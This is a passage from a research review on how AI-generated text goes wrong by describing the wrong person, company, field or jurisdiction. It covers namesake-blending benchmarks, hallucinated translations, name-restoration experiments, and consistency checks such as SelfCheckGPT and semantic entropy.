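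The code that Min (2023) released has the same design. Users must supply a topic with each text, and the topic must be the exact title of a Wikipedia page. The program requests passages for the topic and the atomic fact together, and its prompt to the verifying model begins by naming the topic. If Wikipedia had a page called "Norden Pumps (Aarhus)", the three reports would in principle get 90, 0 and 40. In practice, the Leeds report might get somewhat more than 0, because when Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the verifier, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts.

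Their human graders could also catch a substitution. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*, and the graders marked every fact in the sentence "Irrelevant". The published figures show that irrelevant facts lowered the score, although the instructions treated them as material to remove from the biography. For PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, 64.9% of the results were supported facts, 11.1% were unsupported facts and 14.8% were irrelevant facts. In the rest, the system gave no answer. Its FActScore was 71.5%, which is the share of supported facts when irrelevant facts are included in the total. Without them, the score would have been about 85%.

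Checking the text against the requested subject's page is the best of these remedies for a substitution, but it only works if that page exists. If the topic does not match a title in the database, the released program stops with an error and returns no score. An error is better than a misleading 100, but it means the check cannot be used for most companies and private individuals, where readers are least likely to notice a mix-up. For wrong-domain text, even an existing page may not help. An article on notice periods could cover both English and Scottish law, so it would support an answer about the wrong one.

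Users can replace Wikipedia with their own file of titles and texts, such as extracts from a company register. Companies with the same name then need different titles, because the program skips any entry whose title has already appeared when it builds its database. If a file listed both firms as "Norden Pumps", the database would keep only the first. If that were the Leeds firm, the Leeds report would get 100 and a flawless report on the Aarhus firm would get 0, without any warning. Someone has to identify the right company before the check begins and put an identifier, such as its registration number, in the title.

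Limiting the evidence to one page also makes the checker reject some true claims. In the study by Min and colleagues, the page on the newspaper *Românul* listed Zamfir Arbore as a member of its staff, but Arbore's own page did not mention this. Of 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, three were true according to other web sources. Widening the search would recover such facts, but it would also bring back the namesakes unless the checker first confirmed that each new document was about the right person.

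A low score against the requested page also doesn't show what went wrong. A report that gets 0 could describe another company or be pure invention, and the repairs are different. The other two scores help identify the cause. With the claims grouped, a substitution still gets 100, while an invented report gets 0. The open-source score is the worst at ranking the reports, but it helps explain the mixed report's 40. That score could come from six inventions, but the report's 100 against the open source shows that the six claims are true of some other firm.

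## Experiments with shared names and altered entities

The scores for the Norden Pumps reports follow from definitions, so they can't measure how often models write such texts. Several research groups have tested this by giving models names shared by more than one person, or documents in which the researchers had changed the names.

### Biographies for 500 shared names

Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles on different people or things with the same name. For each name, a search program fetched five 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Together, the five passages covered about 2.2 people of that name on average. A model then had to write a short biography using only those passages and citing them.

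Each passage came with its article title, including any description in brackets. Llama-13b-chat merged the two men named Dick Hanley into one biography even though one of the titles identified its subject as a swimmer.

Three freelance fact-checkers read 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models, and gave each a FActScore and a D-FActScore. D-FActScore requires all the facts about one apparent person to match the same page. The fact-checkers also counted how many people each text seemed to describe and how many real people its facts belonged to.

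| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people per text | Real people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu, another open model of the same size, on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the texts and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages. A copied sentence is almost always true of somebody, so it raises FActScore even when the sentence before it came from another person's article. Tulu copied less and got more individual facts wrong, but it mixed people up less.

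The last two columns give a rough idea of how common the blends were. Nearly every Llama biography read as the life of one person, yet the facts belonged to 1.7 people on average. About 70 of the 100 biographies were blends if each blend combined two people, and fewer were if some combined more. ChatGPT usually described two people separately, which is a reasonable reply to a name with no other details, but its score also fell by 6.2 points.

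Chiang and Lee then ran their automatic version of the score on all 500 names and five models. It was more lenient than people were. On the same 100 Llama texts, it gave a D-FActScore of 86.4, while people had given 78.4, so the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore shrank from 16.4 points to 8.9. The paper's abstract puts the gap at over 10% for all four open models, but only Llama-13b-chat reaches that figure in the published results.

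Llama-70b-chat scored 86.4 on the full set, barely better than Llama-13b-chat's 86.0. The larger model included more people in each text but didn't properly separate them.

When the passages covered several people but the text described only one, that person had the most-viewed Wikipedia page of the group in only 45% to 55% of cases. A reader therefore can't assume that a biography is about the best-known person with that name.

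### Questions with several right answers

A biography gives a model many chances to mix people up. Lee and colleagues reduced the task to one fact per person or thing in AmbigDocs, a collection of 36,098 questions such as "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" Senator Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Senator Joseph R. Grundy served from 1929 to 1930.

The collection is built from pairs of Wikipedia passages that cover similar topics but concern different people or things with the same name. GPT-4 wrote the first questions from these pairs, and a smaller model trained on its output wrote the rest. In the main test, a model received a question and up to five passages, each of which answered it for a different person or thing. Because the model was given these passages, search failures could not explain its wrong answers.

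A *complete* answer gives every fact with the right full name. Lee and colleagues sort the other replies into four types. Their example shows how five models answered the question about Senator Grundy:

- A *partial* answer names some of the people correctly and leaves out others. Mistral-7b gave only Felix Grundy's dates, with his full name.
- Llama2-13b and GPT-3.5 gave *ambiguous* answers, with Felix's dates for an unspecified "Senator Grundy".
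- Llama2-7b gave a *merged* answer, or blend. It wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.
- In the fourth type, *no answer*, the model declines to reply. None of the five models did so here, and GPT-4 gave a complete answer.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models improve after seeing two worked examples with complete answers. These are the shares of complete and merged answers, in percent:

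| Model | Complete, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, no examples | Merged, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 26.9 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 32.8 | 43.5 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 12.9 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 58.6 | 21.0 | 12.8 |

Without examples, every model merged people or things in about one answer in five. GPT-4 gave the most complete answers but merged just as often as Llama2-7b. Only GPT-4 showed a clear drop in merging when given the two examples.

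Chiang and Lee had tried something similar, but their examples with shared names did not consistently raise D-FActScore. Their sample biographies each described one person and ignored the others with the same name, while the sample answers in AmbigDocs identified both people who shared a name and kept their facts apart. This may explain part of the difference in results.

Lee and colleagues measured how fully an answer pairs each name with its fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models could find the facts when given a single passage, scoring between 0.76 and 0.84, but they scored between 0.23 and 0.47 when given passages on several namesakes. A model that merges two namesakes may still tell them apart internally, since *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that models' internal representations separate namesakes fairly well.

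The merged share may not be an accurate count of blends, because a program sorted the answers by matching words and labeled an answer "merged" if it fit no other category. An answer that names Felix Grundy correctly and then adds Joseph's dates without a name would also be labeled "merged". Some merged answers are easy to spot because their dates are impossible, such as a senator serving in 1929 and "again" in 1829. The dates in the Hanley biography, 1936 and 1970, are plausible for one person.

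### How much does rewriting the claims help?

Gunjal and Durrett measured how much added context helps a checker with shared names. They took 726 claims from AmbigBio that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and any support came from the right person's page. They compared bare atomic facts with three kinds of rewriting: a simple prompt that adds context from the biography, the rewriting step from SAFE, and their own molecular facts. These are the results, in percent:

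| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 68.7 | 77.5 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2 | 84.3 | 33.6 | 15.6 |
| SAFE rewriting | 73.4 | 81.3 | 31.9 | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7 | 81.5 | 38.8 | 15.0 |

The simple prompt did best overall. But only about 16% of the claims were unsupported, so the overall score mostly measures how well a checker confirms true claims. Molecular facts did best on the unsupported claims, which matter more for finding errors. With molecular facts, the checker still accepted about 71 of the roughly 116 unsupported claims, compared with about 90 with bare atomic facts. Some of these misses may be due to the verifying model rather than the wording of the claims.

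Most of the overall improvement came from true claims that were originally supported by several namesakes' pages. This happened with 16.2% of the claims as atomic facts, 9.2% as molecular facts and 7.9% after the simple rewriting. The simple prompt lowered the rate by adding a lot of detail. When people examined 25 rewritten claims from each method, they judged 14 of the simple ones overloaded and 7 still ambiguous, compared with 6 overloaded and 6 ambiguous among the molecular facts.

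Rewriting can also raise a score. *DnDScore* (2024) found that adding context to claims after splitting them made FActScore almost 13% higher, although the number of claims stayed the same. A change in the score after rewriting therefore doesn't by itself show that the text mixes people up. *DnDScore* concludes that rewritten claims are not enough on their own.

### Restoring the familiar name

In AmbigBio and AmbigDocs, the misplaced facts came from the passages given to the model, but they can also come from what a model learned in training. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher asks a model to summarize the essay, and the summary correctly describes Confucius as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which hides the student's mistake.

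To measure this, Li and colleagues changed names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked eight models to summarise them. They made the changes in two ways. The "soft" method adds random noise to a model's numerical representation of a name and substitutes the nearest word in the vocabulary, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. The "hard" method uses a language model to propose a different name of the same type and similar length. A program then checked whether each summary contained the altered name, the original, both or neither. They counted a case as "harmful factuality" if the summary contained the original name but not the altered one.

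The published rates look low because the summaries left out most of the altered entities. With soft alterations, GPT-4o left out over 80% of them. The middle column below divides the number of restored entities by the number that the summary mentioned in either form, which better shows how often a model restores an altered entity when it mentions one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Restored, soft | Restored, soft, among those mentioned | Restored, hard |
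|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 41 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88 | 33 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 32 | 2.11 |
| o1 | 3.88 | 25 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81 | 19 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.78 | 20 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.84 | 13 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.88 | 6 | 1.52 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models restore more, presumably because they contain more knowledge about the world. The results for soft alterations support this within the Llama family and for GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini. But size explains at most part of the difference, because o4-mini, a compact model, had the highest rate of all, and the two smallest Llama models were level on hard alterations.

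The gap between soft and hard alterations may reflect how odd the altered text looks. The soft method replaces even multi-word names with a single word, which a model may be more likely to treat as a mistake.

Entities central to a text were restored most often. When Li and colleagues changed only entities in the main theme, GPT-4o restored 20.51% of them after soft alterations and 7.04% after hard ones. Entities in the first quarter of a text were also restored more often than later ones, at 11.81% compared with 0.97% in the last quarter. Much of that difference arises because summaries mention more from the beginning of a text.

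Names that occur more than once complicate the result. When Li and colleagues excluded these names in a separate check with hard alterations, GPT-4o's rate for the first quarter of the text fell from 4.39% to 1.67%. Repeated names are often the most important ones in a text, which could explain the drop. But if an original name survived elsewhere in the text, the model could also have copied it from there instead of correcting the alteration from memory.

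A restored name would pass any check against real-world facts because it is the true name. FActScore, for example, would count it as correct when using Wikipedia as its source. A comparison with the altered document would catch the error, unless the checker made the same correction. One restored name is usually an error of detail, but if it is the name of the document's subject, the summary can describe something else. Li and colleagues counted entities rather than whole summaries, so their figures don't show how often that happened.

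Instructing GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text and no internal knowledge roughly halved the rate at which they restored the original names. This is a simple precaution for anyone who needs a summary of what a document says, including its mistakes, but it doesn't prevent a sizeable share of the restorations.

### True events in a false order

In all these experiments, the errors concern whom or what a claim is about. MontageLie, the test by Zheng and colleagues, instead concerns the order of events. It has 1,303 cases taken from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote them as a smooth story. As in the story of Amy, Mike and John, each event still happened to the right characters and only the order is false.

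Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by AUC, which here is the chance, in percent, that the checker scores a correct summary above a false one. Guessing gets 50. FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, got 50.45. When GPT-4o-mini instead read the source and the whole summary and gave a single score, it got 64.23.

MontageLie doesn't test identity, so a whole-text judge could score higher or lower than 64 on blends. The comparison is still relevant to claim-by-claim checking because the same model was used for both methods. It scored almost 14 points higher when judging the whole text than when checking separate claims, which suggests that splitting the text removed information the model could partly use. A blend also consists of true claims in a false relation, and splitting treats it the same way.

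Reading the whole text was still far from enough. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.77 on the most heavily shuffled stories but 58.57 on the most lightly shuffled ones. Several small models guessed even when they saw the full text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the false stories that it later judged, so the result might differ for stories written by people.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, keeps the separate claims and adds a check of their order. It divides the claims into events, such as a resignation, and descriptions, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It then computes:

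$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

$S_E$ is the share of event claims that the source supports, and $S_D$ is the same share for descriptions. $S_{EO}$ measures how well the order of the supported events matches the source, from 0 (completely reversed) to 1 (the same order). The weight $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are events. A text containing only true events in reverse order would score 100% on FActScore and 0 on DoveScore.

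DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.25, which is 14.8 points above FActScore but only about one point above having GPT-4o-mini read the whole text. On the most lightly shuffled stories, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Its practical advantage is that it shows whether the error is in the claims or in their order. To detect frame-level errors, it would need a term for whether the claims concern the requested subject.

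### Old models, new agents

The models in the AmbigBio and AmbigDocs experiments, such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, are several generations old, and their rates shouldn't be applied to the systems of 2026. GPT-4o-mini, the main model in MontageLie, dates from 2024. Only *Harmful Factuality* gives a hint about whether newer models do better, and its results aren't encouraging. Its two newest models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from 2025, had the two highest rates of restored names in summaries, whichever way the names had been altered.

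The experiments on shared names also cover a narrow range of situations. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so mix-ups were probably more common than in ordinary requests. Because their requests were not meant to refer to a particular person, AmbigBio can measure blends but not substitutions. Wikipedia makes the task easier than the open web does, because each person has a separate article, often with a title that distinguishes them. AmbigDocs includes places, temples and music albums as well as people, but it also relies on Wikipedia.

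Newer work studies agents that search over many steps before they answer. *Phantom Merge* (2026) defines an error in which an agent settles on one thing and then makes a claim about it that the evidence on that thing does not support. The unsupported detail may belong to another thing the agent came across, or it may be a condition from the user's request that the agent states as fact. In the second case, an agent asked for a pump manufacturer in Aarhus would settle on the Leeds firm and falsely state that it is in Aarhus. The definition covers only claims about the thing the agent chose, so an accurate report on the Leeds firm would not contain this error, even if the user had wanted the other company.

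*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) concerns an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars. The agent first collects profile pages, such as a university homepage, which determine which scholar the dossier describes. A wrong profile affects every publication, grant and summary added to the dossier afterward. The profiles are a good place to look for a mix-up because people can check them quickly.

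Another system, *mimeo* (2026), gathers a well-known person's published work and turns it into instructions for AI agents. To avoid combining, for example, an economist and a basketball coach with the same name, it runs one web search and uses a language model to check whether the name is ambiguous before it collects anything. If the name is ambiguous, the user picks the person, or the program stops if no user is available.

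Some evidence suggests that an explicit step of this kind can work well. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is a database of facts drawn from a language model, with a separate entry for each person or thing. When the system matched two mentions with the same name, the match was correct in 98% of cases. All 100 sampled pairs that shared a name but had separate entries were in fact different people or things. The system was less accurate when the names differed, and 9% of the aliases it assigned to an existing entry belonged to something else.

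## Experiments with text set in the wrong field or jurisdiction

A text can describe the wrong thing even when every person and company in it is the right one. The Scottish tenant had no namesake but still got an account of the wrong legal system, English law. Such an answer may never state which legal system it describes.

### How a text ends up in the wrong field

Wrong-domain text usually starts with words that mean different things in different places. Two countries can have different rules on the same subject. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so correct documentation for one version misleads users of the other. The birds called robins in Britain and America belong to different families. Drugs with similar names, such as Celebrex (for arthritis) and Celexa (for depression), are a borderline case, because entity linking could separate them like any other names.

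Abbreviations cause the same trouble. Suppose a cardiologist's letter says that a patient with "MS" gets breathless on the stairs and has a heart murmur. The patient's daughter gives a model the letter and asks for a leaflet about MS. Here the letters stand for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, but the model makes these five claims:

1. MS damages the coating around nerve fibres.
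2. It is more common in women than in men.
3. It often causes numbness in the arms or legs.
4. Brain scans can show the damage.
5. Several drugs reduce the number of relapses.

All five claims are true of multiple sclerosis, and only the one about women is also true of mitral stenosis. A claim-by-claim checker that searches a whole encyclopedia would score the leaflet 100%, while one that used only an article on mitral stenosis would score it 20% at best. The leaflet doesn't contradict itself, and it doesn't confuse the patient with anyone else.

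The murmur mentioned in the letter was enough to determine the meaning. A likely reason for such mistakes is that a word's most common sense in a model's training data outweighs the clues in the request. Machine translation researchers observed something similar years before chatbots became popular.

### Medical leaflets in place of translations

Translation is well suited to measuring this because the source sentence determines what the output should be about. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences, then tested it on medical text, software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Given the German for "But be subtle about it", the system wrote that "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment" and added a reference to section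 5.2. This output would be normal in a medicine's information sheet, but it is unrelated to the source sentence.

One of the researchers judged 100 sentences from each field without knowing which system had produced them. He rated fluency by reading only the translation, and accuracy by comparing the translation with the source. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had the wrong content. The table compares the neural system with an older statistical one, which assembles translations from matched phrases.

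| Translation | Hallucinations in medical text | Hallucinations in the other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Neural system trained to recover the source | 1% | 29% |

The usual quality score, BLEU, did not show this difference. BLEU rates a translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100. Outside medicine, the statistical system averaged 11.8 and the neural system 11.7, even though the statistical system mostly wrote clumsy sentences about the right subject and the neural system often wrote smooth sentences about the wrong one.

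Unfamiliar words don't fully explain the failures. About a fifth of the words in the software texts were missing from the training data, slightly more than in the Koran or the subtitles, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on software, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles. Müller and colleagues point to the design of neural systems, which have no explicit mechanism to make them cover the source sentence. If a source is very unlike the training data, such a system can in effect ignore it and produce the kind of text it was trained to write.

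Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found nearly the same rates with two other annotators, 33% to 35% outside medicine and 1% to 2% within it. They also explained why a system that starts badly does not recover. In standard training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, which may be wrong.

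To test this, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more likely only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally likely. In one example that fits this pattern, the source is a verse of the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system began correctly with "Do not" but continued "drive or use machines", a standard warning about medicines.

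A different training method, which scores whole sentences the model has written, reduced the rates to 26–29%. Searching through more candidate translations for the most probable one increased hallucinations. With standard training, the rate rose from 27–28% when the system kept one candidate at a time to 37–39% when it kept fifty.

Later researchers called such output *detached* from the source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished it from output that repeats itself, and showed that particular kinds of noise in the training data can produce either. Detached output can also occur when the test text comes from the same field as the training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a system on general German–English data and tested it on a clean, held-out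 part of the same data. From 1.3 million translations they selected 3,415, mostly ones that automatic methods had marked as suspicious, and asked professional translators to label them. The translators found 118 fully detached translations and 90 strongly detached ones, which kept some link to the source. These numbers don't show how often detached translations occur in general, because the selection favoured bad translations.

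One strongly detached translation turned a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm into a sentence about a hotel in central Stockholm, near the station. Both sentences name Stockholm, so a check of names would not catch the error. The taxonomy puts mistranslated names in a separate category because even a wrong translation of a name is based on the name in the source.

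### How newer translation systems do

Broader training data seems to have removed much of the problem with unfamiliar fields, but not with unfamiliar languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested the M2M family, which was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. Medical text no longer consistently raised the hallucination rate. For languages with little training data, the largest model hallucinated in 0.6% of medical sentences and 1.0% of Wikipedia sentences.

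A wider test covered translation between English and 32 other languages. For languages with little data, the three M2M models produced detached or repetitive translations at average rates between 11% and 15%, and the detached ones were more common. For languages with the most data, the average was at most 0.025%. A few of the languages with little data account for much of that group's high average, because its median was below 3% for every model.

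For languages with plenty of data, translators built on large language models rarely write unrelated text. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested one such system, ALMA-7B-R, on half a million English news sentences for each of five target languages. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations and 0.46% of the Chinese ones. Further training, in which the model learned to prefer sound translations to its own hallucinated ones, cut the flagged share by 96% on average. But the same detector chose the training examples and measured the improvement, so these figures leave out any errors it misses.

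The drop from 35% to below 0.5% is between two tests that aren't directly comparable. Müller and colleagues judged samples by hand and deliberately chose fields far from the training data, while the newer test used news text and counted only what a program flagged.

*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports that language models also write fluent additions that are only partially or minimally detached from the source. Such an addition can go unnoticed in an otherwise accurate translation.

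Commercial systems still produce unrelated text in some languages. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested them on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. One sentence in Kanuri, a West African language, was about Panama requiring face masks outdoors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite translated it as a statement about the Panama Papers and how the rich hide their assets. GPT-5.4 translated another Kanuri sentence, about time limits on surveillance powers, as a statement that people have ten fingers and ten toes.

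Four people rated samples of Gemini's translations into English. They found critical errors in 38% to 60% of sentences translated from Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan, depending on the rater, and in at most 2.4% of those translated from Hindi. Critical errors also include incomprehensible or dangerously misleading translations, so the Dinka figure overstates how often the output was about something else. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, often giving insufficient knowledge of the language as the reason. A refusal doesn't help an aid worker who needs a translation quickly, but it is safer than a fluent translation that describes the wrong thing.

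Most of the language models in this test were small, cheap versions, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so stronger models may do better. For widely used languages, though, wholly unrelated translations are now rare.

### Medicine and law: little evidence on whole texts

A model that translates well may still pick the wrong meaning of "MS" or the wrong country's law. The evidence on these errors is much more limited than the evidence on shared names, which AmbigBio and AmbigDocs tested directly. In the medical and legal experiments below, models chose labels rather than writing text.

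*A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) tested language models on medical transcripts, using 4,921 of them from more than 40 specialties. Before any correction, the models assigned the right specialty in 45% to 65% of cases. Zhao and Liu traced 58% of the errors on this task to gaps in knowledge, such as misunderstood terminology, and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. The models did somewhat better with European Union legal documents, assigning the right subject in 60% to 75% of cases.

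Low accuracy at recognising a specialty suggests that models could also write for the wrong one, but recognising and writing are different tasks. A transcript of a heart operation could reasonably be labelled surgery or cardiology, and a model that doesn't pick the expected label might still summarise it accurately. A model could also label the cardiologist's letter correctly and still explain "MS" as multiple sclerosis in the leaflet.

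Even this indirect evidence is missing for jurisdictions. The legal documents in that test all came from the European Union, so a model had no opportunity to apply another jurisdiction's law. None of these results shows how often a model answers a question about Scotland with English law.

Researchers could usefully test models by asking the same question about two jurisdictions with different rules. They should count answers that give the other jurisdiction's real rule separately from answers that invent a rule, because the first kind can pass a check against a library of real laws. They should also include questions where the jurisdiction is clear only from a detail earlier in the conversation, because real users often leave out a phrase like "in Scotland" that would make the question easier. Models could also fail when the jurisdiction is clear, for instance if a search returns the wrong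 country's statute.

### Engineers who look for the earliest fault

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct measure of answers that start from the wrong place, using a benchmark of examination-style problems in five branches of engineering. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, which gave 411 readings.

The experts checked each answer for six errors in a fixed order and stopped at the first one they found. They looked first for an invented value or equation, then for a problem framed wrongly before any equation applied, for example through a wrong boundary condition or an ignored constraint. Next they looked for a wrong formula, a wrong unit, a wrong sign and finally a slip in the calculation. The order matters because a badly framed problem can make every later number wrong.

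| Earliest fault | Expert readings | Share | Answers with this as the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value or equation | 7 | 2% | 3 |
| Problem framed wrongly | 37 | 9% | 13 |
| Wrong formula or principle | 73 | 18% | 23 |
| Wrong unit | 1 | under 1% | 0 |
| Wrong sign or direction | 11 | 3% | 4 |
| Calculation slip | 261 | 64% | 87 |
| No error | 21 | 5% | 7 |

Wrong framing accounted for 3% of wrong answers on easy problems, 13% on intermediate ones and 7% on advanced ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest share of any model, at 16%, but that was only three of its 19 wrong answers in the sample. The strongest models solved nearly every problem, so framing errors were a tiny share of all their answers.

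The 9% does not measure how often text is set in the wrong domain, because ignoring a constraint is usually a smaller mistake than applying another field's rules. Examination questions also tend to make their field obvious. One in the benchmark, for example, names the equation to use and supplies every value. A colleague's request to "check the load on this beam" leaves the building code, the country and the safety margin open. Framing errors may well be more common with requests like this, but the benchmark can't show whether they are.

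Gull and colleagues also tested whether checks can detect a wrong principle behind correct numbers. They took correct answers and changed the stated rule in one step without changing any figures. In one case, they changed the rule to a channel's wetted perimeter divided by its area, but left the figures calculated as area divided by perimeter. Automatic checks of the numbers caught none of 60 such changes. Four language model judges caught about a third at best.

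### What can reveal a wrong field

Entity matching compares names, so it can't detect an error that involves no wrong name. It may even give false reassurance, as with the two sentences about Stockholm. The Panama Papers translation is a little easier, because an accurate linker would distinguish the leaked documents from the country. The leaflet about MS names no person or company to check. A linker that also covered diseases could match "MS" to an entry, but it would first have to determine what "MS" meant, which is what the model got wrong.

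Comparing the meaning of the output with the source works better, at least in translation. Tang and colleagues used a detector that scores how similar in meaning a source sentence and its translation are, and a low score suggests a hallucination. Native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations they checked and 87% of the flagged German ones. The detector's warnings were therefore usually right, but these figures don't measure how many errors it missed.

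*Back-translation* applies the same idea by translating the output into the original language and comparing the result with the source. The sentence about kidney patients, translated back, would not match the original advice to be subtle. Müller and colleagues used a version of this in training, teaching the system to recover the source from its own translation, which produced the modest drop from 35% to 29% in their table. They did not test back-translation as a check on finished text, where it might do better or worse.

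Outside translation, a checker could read an answer, work out which question it seems to address and compare that with the real question. From the MS leaflet, it would probably reconstruct a question about a nerve disease, which doesn't fit a cardiologist's letter. But from the Scottish tenant's answer, it might reconstruct "How much notice must my landlord give?", which is what the tenant asked. Neither question would mention Scotland, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

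Vocabulary can help reveal such errors. "Pharmacokinetic" is out of place in a film subtitle, and "nerve fibres" is suspicious in a leaflet based on a letter about a heart murmur. In the tenant's case, a reference to the county court would reveal the error, because Scotland has sheriff courts instead. Vocabulary helps less when the fields are more similar. English and Scottish answers both use words like "landlord", "rent" and "notice", and the manuals for two versions of a program may share nearly all their words.

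The most practical safeguard is to require each text to state its field, jurisdiction and version at the start. If an answer begins "This answer assumes a private tenancy in England", a tenant outside England can see the problem without knowing any law, and a program can compare the statement with the request. None of these experiments measured how well this works. A model could also write "Scotland" at the top and give English rules below, so a checker has to compare the stated jurisdiction with both the rules in the answer and the user's request.

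## Checks based on consistency and model confidence

Most small companies and private individuals have no reference page against which to check a text about them. Three kinds of check are easy to run and need no outside source. They look for contradictions within the text, disagreement between repeated answers, or words that the model gave a low probability.

### Contradictions within one text

To search for contradictions, a program splits the text into statements and pairs each statement with every other. An entailment model then labels each pair as agreeing, conflicting or neither. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten statements to 19,900 for 200, so in a long report the program has to pick out pairs on the same topic first.

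In the mixed report on Norden Pumps, 24 of the 45 pairs combine an Aarhus claim with a Leeds claim, but the search finds a conflict only if the two claims in a pair cover the same point. The Hanley biography has no such pair, and every claim in the Leeds report fits the same firm, so the search finds no conflict in either.

A search for contradictions can also raise false alarms. A text may correctly give different birth dates for two men named Joseph F. Smith, and a program that treats them as one person would report a contradiction.

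### Comparing repeated answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this to check a text without consulting a source. It generated 20 more answers to the same request and asked a second model whether each one supported a given sentence. "Yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average was the sentence's score. A high score means the other answers mostly fail to support the sentence.

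The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. The passage scores correlated at 0.78 with human judgments of accuracy, or 0.76 with only four extra answers. The best score based on word probabilities reached 0.58. When the second model compared the passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. Repeated answers are therefore a good but weaker substitute for a source.

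Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the disagreement in a different way. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. A program groups answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
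3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If $x$ is the question, $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning and $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer falls in that group, the formula is:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

When the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can stand in for $P(c \mid x)$. Suppose that a user has been discussing the Dick Hanley of American football and asks which sport Hanley was known for. Ten answers could give these results:

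| Answers about the football figure | Answers about the swimmer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |
| 1 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

The even split gives $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) = \ln 2$. Ten answers about the wrong man give $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, the same as ten answers about the right one. Semantic entropy can therefore show that a model's answers are split between two people, but not that they all describe the wrong one.

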